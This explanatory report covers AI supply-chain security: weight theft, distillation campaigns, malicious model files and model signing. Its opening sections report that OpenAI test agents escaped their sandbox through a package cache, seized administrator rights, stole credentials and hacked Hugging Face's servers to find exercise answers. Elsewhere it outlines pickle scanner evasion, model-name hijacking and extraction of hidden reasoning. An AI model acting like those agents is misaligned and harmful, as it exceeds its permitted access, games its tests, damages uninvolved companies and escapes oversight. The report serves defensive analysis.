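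The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed software packages. OpenAI therefore let them use Artifactory, a package cache made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own network and which could reach the internet. This setup relied on the mistaken assumption that an agent without its own connection was isolated, even though it could use a service that had one. Many of the sandboxes also shared a single Artifactory credential.

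Agents found the gap well before the breach. In May some began leaving notes for one another in the cache, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June others gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning on 27 June. Staff traced the scanning to the tests, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Responders discovered the takeover only after heavy agent traffic caused an Artifactory outage on 4 July. They rebuilt the service, stopped giving new jobs the shared credential and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

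The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their notes. Several agents worked out that Hugging Face might store the solutions. One found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. Agents then uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets while processing it, and later uploaded datasets that made the servers run the agents' commands.

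Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. Starting from one worker, they gained administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The damage could have spread much further because many developers install models and packages from the site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published packages were clean.

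Meanwhile, in another attack inside OpenAI's own network, an agent made Artifactory store an image chosen by the agent under the name of a trusted one. The next sandbox to request the trusted image could have started the agent's version instead, but OpenAI found no sign that any sandbox did.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort security signals, and the combination of several signals revealed the agents. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. When its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

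OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI itself. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 secrets from the company's cloud credential store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

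OpenAI shut down the research model and removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines, which isolate it more strictly from the host computer, behind two independent layers of network control. The company also extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, with alerts that can page staff at any hour. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what the monitoring needed to catch.

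Fortune (2026) called the episode "the first significant autonomous AI hack". A security engineer could also describe it as an ordinary failure of isolation: a shared password, a service that bridged two networks, credentials left in public and alerts that led to no action. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* leans toward this view by separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and OpenAI agrees that the old rules about limiting permissions and separating networks still apply. This view explains the agents' route very well, but it explains less well their speed or the number of unknown flaws they found in a commercial product. The July repairs closed the holes that OpenAI knew about, and the agents took a day to find another. A human intruder of similar skill might have done the same, but few companies would expect one during a routine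 test.

### Credentials or weights

Many practitioners think real attacks on AI systems still go through developer tools and packages, while attacks through the weights remain mostly a research topic. Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, said in ITPro that the March compromise was more serious than earlier incidents because it went beyond "an abuse of model behavior".

Nobody in either LiteLLM attack appears to have altered a model. The attackers wanted credentials, and within about four and a half hours of the October release they were testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. LiteLLM reported that in May 2026 another campaign corrupted more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the official client library of the AI company Mistral. Even malicious model files have often been ordinary malware. Cesarano and Monperrus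 cite about 100 models, found on Hugging Face in 2024, that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them, regardless of what the model had learned. The dataset that gave attackers access to Hugging Face's servers worked in a similar way, by attacking the program that read it, and no model had to train on it.

The incident record is skewed toward attacks on software, though, because they are easier to detect. Stolen credentials turn up in archives, their use shows up on cloud bills, and malware can crash a developer's editor, but a dormant backdoor in a model's weights leaves no such trace. An attacker who gains access through a compromised package may also be able to reach the weights, so software attacks and weight tampering are better seen as steps in one attack than as competing priorities for defenders.

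### What the defences would have stopped

Pinning means telling the installer exactly which version of a package to fetch. A lock file extends this to every dependency and stores a hash of each one, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. In March, pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, whose builders had pinned its dependencies. It would probably have protected LiteLLM itself if the project had pinned Trivy by hash rather than by label, because the attackers had moved the labels. In October, pinning protected anyone who stayed on an older version. At OpenAI, a sandbox that requested its image by hash would have rejected the swapped one, but pinning would not have kept the agents from breaking into Artifactory.

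Users who pin package versions must still upgrade eventually, and may install a malicious release when they do. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore recent releases, such as those from the last three days. Administrators removed both malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. A cooldown works only if someone else installs the package sooner and notices the problem, and it does little against an invented package name that an attacker registered months ago. Urgent security fixes have to bypass it.

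Isolated build machines start clean for each job, get only the credentials that job requires, and are deleted afterwards. This setup would have stopped the March attack at LiteLLM, because a poisoned scanner on its own machine would have found no publishing credentials to steal. It failed in October because the attackers had the owner's authority over the pipeline and didn't need to break out of any part of it. OpenAI also isolated its sandboxes for each run, but they all depended on a cache that persisted between runs. One group of agents left material for forging administrator access in the cache, and a different model used it to regain control on 19 July.

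A signed build record, or attestation, names the source code, the build service and the hash of the finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading build records. Level 1 requires a record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that a corrupted step can't forge the record. A related framework, in-toto, lets each party sign a statement about the step it performed.

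The March attackers uploaded their files directly, so the files had no record from the official pipeline. An installer that required one would have refused them, but LiteLLM did not yet offer such records to its users and planned to add them only after the attack. In October the signature was genuine, but Help Net Security reported that the container image's record gave its source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". A program that checked only for a valid signature would have approved the malware. Comparing the source with the expected name would have caught the extra hyphen.

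At OpenAI, checking provenance records could have exposed the swapped image, but it would not have kept any agent off the internet. Such records also fit models poorly. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that neither SLSA nor in-toto can represent a model's descent from several other models and datasets.

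## Theft of a model, by taking its weights or copying its answers

An intruder who gets into an AI company's servers, through a corrupted package or a stolen credential, can copy the model's weights. A rival can copy much of what the model does without breaking in, by sending it questions and training another model on the answers. The company can try to keep the weights secret, but it has to release the answers because it sells them.

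### What a thief gains from the weights

A stolen copy gives its holder a trained model without the cost of training, and running it is cheap by comparison. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which just fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each. A well-funded criminal group could rent such a server. The developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a downloaded open-weight model. The thief can also test attacks on the copy in private, without leaving failed attempts in the developer's logs, and then try the successful ones on the hosted original.

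Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were going after proprietary models and source code, with motives including espionage, extortion and the theft of computing power, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Stolen weights would not include the training data or the know-how behind the next version, which are stored elsewhere. The stolen model would therefore become outdated, but it could still do harm.

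Developers can encrypt a model's weights in storage, but chips need the decrypted weights to compute. Readable weights therefore exist wherever the model runs, and a company has to guard every data centre that serves it. Some newer chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, proposed a scale for this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They began with the attackers, whom they sorted into five classes by resources and skill. They then identified 38 distinct routes to the weights and estimated how feasible each route was for each class, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was one of the authors. A security level is a set of protections that should stop the matching class of attacker:

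| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The routine operations of the most capable states |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Levels 4 and 5 cover much the same institutions but differ in how high a priority those institutions give to stealing the weights. The feasibility estimates rest on expert judgement because companies rarely publish the details of a break-in.

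The 2024 report offered only preliminary benchmarks for each level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, gives companies something closer to a work plan. It contains 262 controls, which are single requirements that an auditor can check. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, so many cloud companies already know the format. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, but a patient attacker can choose a route that RAND considered unlikely. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months, though a company with a sprawling network may need longer.

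There is little public evidence of which security levels developers meet, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments. Its standard excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders recruited by a state, so it covered only part of what level 3 should stop. In a separate 2026 report on protecting research know-how, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices that the lower levels require. An outside audit would be better evidence than either statement.

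Work on level 5 has reached a first draft of the requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines the level as protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known. The definition probably includes the word "plausibly" because a company can't fully test itself against techniques that nobody outside those states knows. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo called for a national programme to reach level 5.

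Nevo also warned that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, which is a problem for a scale that ranks attackers by their resources. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, which used to take a skilled team. If criminals can buy the same ability, controls that keep them out in 2026 may fail two years later, and a company that still meets every requirement for level 3 will have less protection than that level is meant to provide.

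### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are very large, and few people have a good reason to move them out of the data centre. A company can exploit this by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. If a model has N weights of b bits each, and r bytes per second can leave, the theft takes

t = N × b / (8 × r) seconds.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up one terabyte. If outbound traffic is capped at 1 megabyte per second, stealing the weights takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes about 116 days. The thief has to stay undetected for that whole time, and by the end the developer may have replaced the model.

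A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers routinely do this to save memory, storing each weight in fewer bits and losing some accuracy. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 work out to 4 bits per weight, so a usable model can be half the size that the example assumes.

| Bits per weight | Size of a trillion weights | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 100 KB per second |
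|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 231 days |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 116 days |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 6 days | 58 days |
| 2 | 0.25 terabytes | 3 days | 29 days |

At 2 bits the loss of quality becomes harder to ignore, but a thief may accept it.

The cap also has to leave room for customers. Suppose 100,000 people are using a hosted model at once, and each receives 50 tokens per second at about 4 bytes per token. Their answers total 20 megabytes per second, and a thief with that much capacity could remove a terabyte in 14 hours, so a single company-wide cap would be too loose to help. The company can instead cap each group of chips that runs a copy of the model. A group serving 200 customers sends out only 40 kilobytes per second, so a cap of 100 kilobytes per second leaves it plenty of room. But serving all the customers takes 500 groups, and a thief who controlled them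 all could take a different slice of the file from each, using only the capacity that customers leave free, and finish in about nine hours. The company therefore also needs to monitor the total traffic from all the groups.

These measures give defenders time to stop a theft, but don't stop one by themselves. In OpenAI's sandbox incident, 39 days passed between the first known escape to the internet and the rebuilding of the package cache. Nothing suggests that those agents were after weights, but in that time a thief copying 1 megabyte per second could have taken a one-terabyte model three times over.

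An insider who is allowed into the data centre and can attach a fast drive could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes without using the network. An administrator who sets the cap can also raise it, so a company needs a rule that no one can change the cap or read the weights alone. LiteLLM had a two-person rule in October, and the attackers satisfied it with two stolen tokens.

The known insider cases have been fairly mundane. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. No limit on Mistral's own network could have prevented the leak, because Mistral had given the customer the file. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 small, confidential files about how the company builds and runs its AI computing systems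 to a personal account.

A cap on the rate of outgoing data leaves small files seriously exposed. The add-on that turns a published open-weight model into a company's private product may be only a gigabyte, which could be copied out in under three hours at 100 kilobytes per second. Source code and research notes are even smaller. RAND's report on know-how extends the five security levels to what it calls algorithmic insights and lists 44 ways of stealing them. It acknowledges that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents.

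### How answers become training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 95%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 1%, and the student learns to match all three. With q(v) as the teacher's probability for a token v, and p(v) as the student's, training reduces

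L = −Σ q(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v.

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the token that the teacher chose. The sum then shrinks to a single term, −ln p(Canberra), which leaves out the probabilities the teacher gave to the other tokens. The student learns less from each answer, so the distiller needs many more of them.

The distiller collects tasks, sends them to the teacher, discards poor answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a rival's model writes the answers instead of people. The teacher can also act as a judge. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher marks them against a checklist, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student learns the teacher's judgement without seeing any of its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation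 attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used the company's Claude models as judges in this way.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Distillers want these steps more than the answer itself, because a student model learns more from them. Providers therefore hide this reasoning or show only a summary. OpenAI gives it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. This scheme is vulnerable because the provider's own models must be able to read the block. Researchers who tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026 found that they could get a weaker model from the same provider to write out a stronger model's hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The attacks no longer worked after the researchers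 reported them.

Distillation doesn't copy the weights, and the student needs its own trained base model and its own chips. It is less clear how much ability distillation transfers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models appear to perform comparably to the originals on select benchmarks, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Similar scores on select benchmarks don't show that the models are equal overall. Anthropic says that general reasoning transfers, and that in its own experiments a distilled student gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, but it has not given figures for those experiments. Anthropic thinks the safeguards don't transfer, which is plausible because a distiller collects useful answers and has no reason to collect refusals.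 The student's developer could still add its own safety training.

### The disclosed campaigns

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025 and repeated the charge a year later in a memo to Congress, which Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Anthropic was the first of the two to publish detailed numbers. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, known in the trade as "transfer stations", that run large pools of fake accounts.

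The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
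| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, and the companies rank differently by daily average. Over the periods Anthropic measured, DeepSeek sent more than three times as much traffic per day as Moonshot. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train several versions of its Qwen models.

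An earlier count for Alibaba does not fit easily with the later one. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic told two US senators in June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The discrepancy is a bad sign for detection, because either the June count missed much of the traffic or Alibaba sent at least 122 million more exchanges by the end of July, which would mean that its daily traffic more than tripled after the complaint.

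Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of quietly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who believed they were using Kimi, returned Claude's answers to them and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded messages included internal code and working passwords. Because these exchanges also served customers, the totals measure traffic rather than the amount of training data. Zhipu's figure also consists mostly of requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

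OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a far smaller attempt, which began in early July, to extract hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 4,000 users made 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, that OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July, and that it did not reveal how many attempts succeeded. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it was not sure that all the operators worked together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

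The accusers compete with the accused, and outsiders can't check most of the accusations because the accusers hold the logs. Anthropic also used its February statement to argue for US limits on chip exports to China. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Still, two companies and three US agencies describe similar methods, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own services.

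### Telling a distiller from a customer

A single request from a distiller looks ordinary. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which asks Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its conclusions fully. The request became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts.

Counting requests per account catches some campaigns. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 850 each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Other campaigns sent far too few requests per account to be caught this way. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. In OpenAI's case, users averaged about four requests each over the two days.

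The provider therefore has to find the link between accounts. In February, Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and traced some of them to individual researchers. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans, and when a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Publishing these careless mistakes helps other distillers avoid them.

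In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI listed further signs of distillation in a joint advisory, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The signs include round-the-clock usage and new subscriptions that hit their limits almost at once. An honest business that runs automated agents overnight can show both. Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 22,800 distillers and almost 100,000 ordinary customers, so about four flags in five will be wrong. This is a good reason to trace a whole network of accounts to one organisation before acting, as Anthropic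 describes, though that takes longer.

Bans on their own have done little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, but they also put off honest customers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified before the US Senate in April, described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and said developers' efforts had produced mixed results.

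Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and since version 5.1 of the Fable model, new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with it, a common step in extracting the full reasoning. OpenAI has added a check that holds back answers that might expose hidden reasoning. These barriers seem to work where developers apply them, but distillers look for the least protected model available. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its cyber safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which Zhipu's staff thought less well guarded. If a developer protects only its newest model, distillers may still get what they need from its older ones.

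The agencies also suggest that a provider could vary its answers, limit the depth of its model's reasoning or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. These measures might spoil a training set, but a wrongly flagged customer could pay for one model and receive another, with no way of knowing. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of a similar undisclosed substitution.

### The US government's position and the case against it

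The clearest presidential statement on model theft is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026. Its one paragraph on the subject, section 4(c), gave the defence and energy secretaries, the intelligence director and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint attack exercises and better security for data centres.

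The memorandum does not define malicious distillation, forbid it or require any developer to reach a particular security level. Most of the help it lists would do more against a thief in the data centre than against someone distilling a model through a paid account. Only the shared intelligence would be of much use against the distiller. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), used stronger language. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement to it. CNN reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose distillation "crosses the line into IP theft".

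The volume of copied answers only partly supports the agencies' use of the word "core". If we guess that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the more than 32 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V4 models. A model trained on copied answers still has to learn language and most of its knowledge from other data. However, fine-tuning data shapes a model's skills far more than its size suggests, and distillers went after coding and reasoning skills. The agencies are probably right that distillation saves these companies time and money, but the published figures don't show how much. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that the saving matters because export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power.

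The main objection is that distillation is normal. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper versions for sale, as Anthropic and the three agencies acknowledge, and students and companies fine-tune small models on the answers of big ones. Fortune (2026) observed in February that the line between theft and standard industry practice is unclear. American developers are also badly placed to complain about unauthorised copying, because they trained their models on other people's books and web pages, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated copies.

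Anthropic defines illicit distillation by how it is done: covertly, on an industrial scale, without authorisation and usually by means of fraud. The strongest complaints under that definition concern stolen payment cards and false identities, which would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers. The definition helps less with SenseTime, one of the seven companies that Anthropic named in September. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that people used to reach Claude. Such a buyer needs no fake account and sends no requests to the model it is copying, so the provider's detectors have nothing from the buyer to detect.

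## Signing published models and tracing where they came from

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they are no longer secret, but the people who download them need to know whether their copy matches what the developer released and what the developer built the model from.

### From the maker's upload to a stranger's machine

On Hugging Face, each model sits in a repository, a folder with a version history. The repository usually holds the weights, a settings file that describes the network's shape, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a template for laying out conversations, and a model card, the maker's description of the model. The repository's name combines the publisher's account name and the model's name. Developers put this name in their programs, which download the newest version and load it.

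Anyone with an account can publish a model on Hugging Face. JFrog (2026), which makes the Artifactory cache, counted 1.4 million new models there in 2025, 41% more than the year before and too many for any hub to examine by hand.

In May 2026 someone published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under the account name "Open-OSS". The impostor copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run an included script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that it reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The attackers had almost certainly inflated both numbers, since 657 of the accounts that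 liked it had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository, but users who judged it by its description and popularity would have had no reason to doubt it.

An attacker can also take over a name that people trust. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available, and a stranger can register it and upload a different model under the old model's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded models with hidden code that opened a remote connection, and gained access to the machines that ran them. They also found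 thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could register.

A swapped model is hardest to notice after a company transfers its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, but if an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model. Google began daily scans for orphaned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, but these protect only Google's own catalogue. Developers can protect themselves by pinning the model to one exact version in the repository's history, as with software packages, or by keeping a private copy. Approving models by name is not enough. JFrog describes a certified list without scanning as "a list of names", and reports that 97% of organisations claim certified governance of their AI models.

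### Files that run code when they load

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include importing and calling functions. These calls normally reconstruct the model's layers, but a malicious file uses them to run an attacker's commands while the model is loading.

Safetensors and GGUF (a format for running models on ordinary computers) avoid the problem by storing only numbers and labels in a fixed layout. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after the most widely used software for training models. A safe format stops the weights file from running code, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights or a malicious script distributed with them. The fake Privacy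 Filter, for example, did not need malicious weights.

Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) found that makers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place, and that repositories offering both formats drew 1.7 billion downloads a month.

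Users can load pickle files with a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PickleBall, the loader that the 2025 work introduced, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models because they needed functions not on its list. Scanners instead inspect the file and let the user decide whether to load it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in tests by Qin and colleagues. Of the 8,859 scanned files in the study, Hugging Face labeled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless in their tests, so the "unsafe" label is a poor guide to how much malware there is.

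Scanners also miss attacks. A pickle file can refer to a function by a code number that Python looks up in a table. An earlier instruction in the same file can change that table, so the dangerous function's name never appears as an import. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that follows the instructions one by one without executing them, then judges what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They assembled the benchmark themselves and included the attack they had discovered, so other people's malware may be harder to catch.

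Confirmed malicious files are rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) gives the best recent count because its researchers checked every hit by hand. Their tool scanned 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which proved malicious. That is about one in 3,400, which is a minimum because nobody inspected the models that the tool passed. The malicious models' behaviour ranged from running system commands to opening a remote connection for the attacker. JFrog's 2026 count is 495 malicious models, or roughly one in 4,000 of the more than two million on Hugging Face, although JFrog sells scanning and may define "malicious" differently.

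Because malicious files are rare, even a good scanner's alarms are mostly false. If one file in 3,400 is malicious, a million files contain about 294 malicious ones. A scanner with a false alarm rate of 0.7% would also flag about 7,000 harmless files, or 24 for every malicious one. At PickleScan's rate, it would flag 250,000. Neither count includes poisoned weights, which a scanner for malicious code cannot detect.

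### Signing a model, step by step

Signing lets a downloader check that a file is the one its maker released, wherever they downloaded it. A toy model with three short text files illustrates this. Anyone can recompute the files' hashes with SHA-256, a standard hash function, provided the files contain no line breaks.

| File | Contents | First 8 of the hash's 64 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | abc | ba7816bf |
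| Settings | hello world | b94d27b9 |
| Conversation template | hello | 2cf24dba |

1. The maker calculates the hash of each file.
2. The maker lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest with a private key, which only the maker holds, and publishes the signature beside the model.
4. The downloader checks the signature with the maker's public key, recalculates all three hashes and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch fails the whole model.

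Suppose an attacker at the hub changes one byte in the template, turning "hello" into "Hello". The file's hash now begins with 185f8db3, not the listed 2cf24dba, so the downloader rejects the model. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the maker's signature would no longer match it. The remaining option is to sign the altered manifest with the attacker's own key. That signature would be valid, so the downloader would have to check whose signature it is to detect the change.

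Real models need the same steps on a larger scale. A computer that reads and hashes 2 gigabytes per second would take about 12 minutes to hash the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a separate hash for each file, and for parts of the largest files, so that computers can work on them in parallel. Separate hashes also let a user who needs only the Safetensors copy check that copy alone. The guide advises checking twice, after the download and again just before loading, because someone could alter the file on the user's disk in between.

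In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for this procedure. A single signature covers the entire manifest, including weights, settings and tokenizer, and sits in a separate file, so it works with any model format (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Makers can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore. Sigstore is a signing service that ties a short-lived certificate to the signer's login, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A downloader using Sigstore has to state which identity should have signed the model.

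A signature protects only the files that the model's maker lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and auxiliary files that makers often leave unsigned, even when they sign the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack, but makers on open hubs rarely do so because they treat templates as code they can edit at any time.

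NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This saves publishers work, but a signature made at upload can't be used to detect changes made between training and upload. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with the model before it is signed.

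No reliable public figure exists for the share of models that are signed. Whole-bundle signing is rare on Hugging Face, which is much larger than NGC, and this suggests that the share is low. The share of models whose signatures users check is probably even lower, because Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of any developer verifying a model's origin in the files they analysed.

### Compressed copies of a signed original

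Many people who run models at home use a quantized copy instead of the file the maker signed. Quantizing compresses the weights, often to 4 bits each, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the maker usually produces the copy. Quantizing changes every hash, so the maker's signature cannot be used to verify the copy.

The converter could sign the copy, but the signature would be valid even if the converter had added a backdoor. To check the copy, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether an outsider could do this. Two had no usable weights, and none of the other 198 recorded all the information needed. Nineteen named the release of the conversion program, but none described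 the compiler, processor and rounding settings. GGUF has no field for these details, so the converters were only partly to blame.

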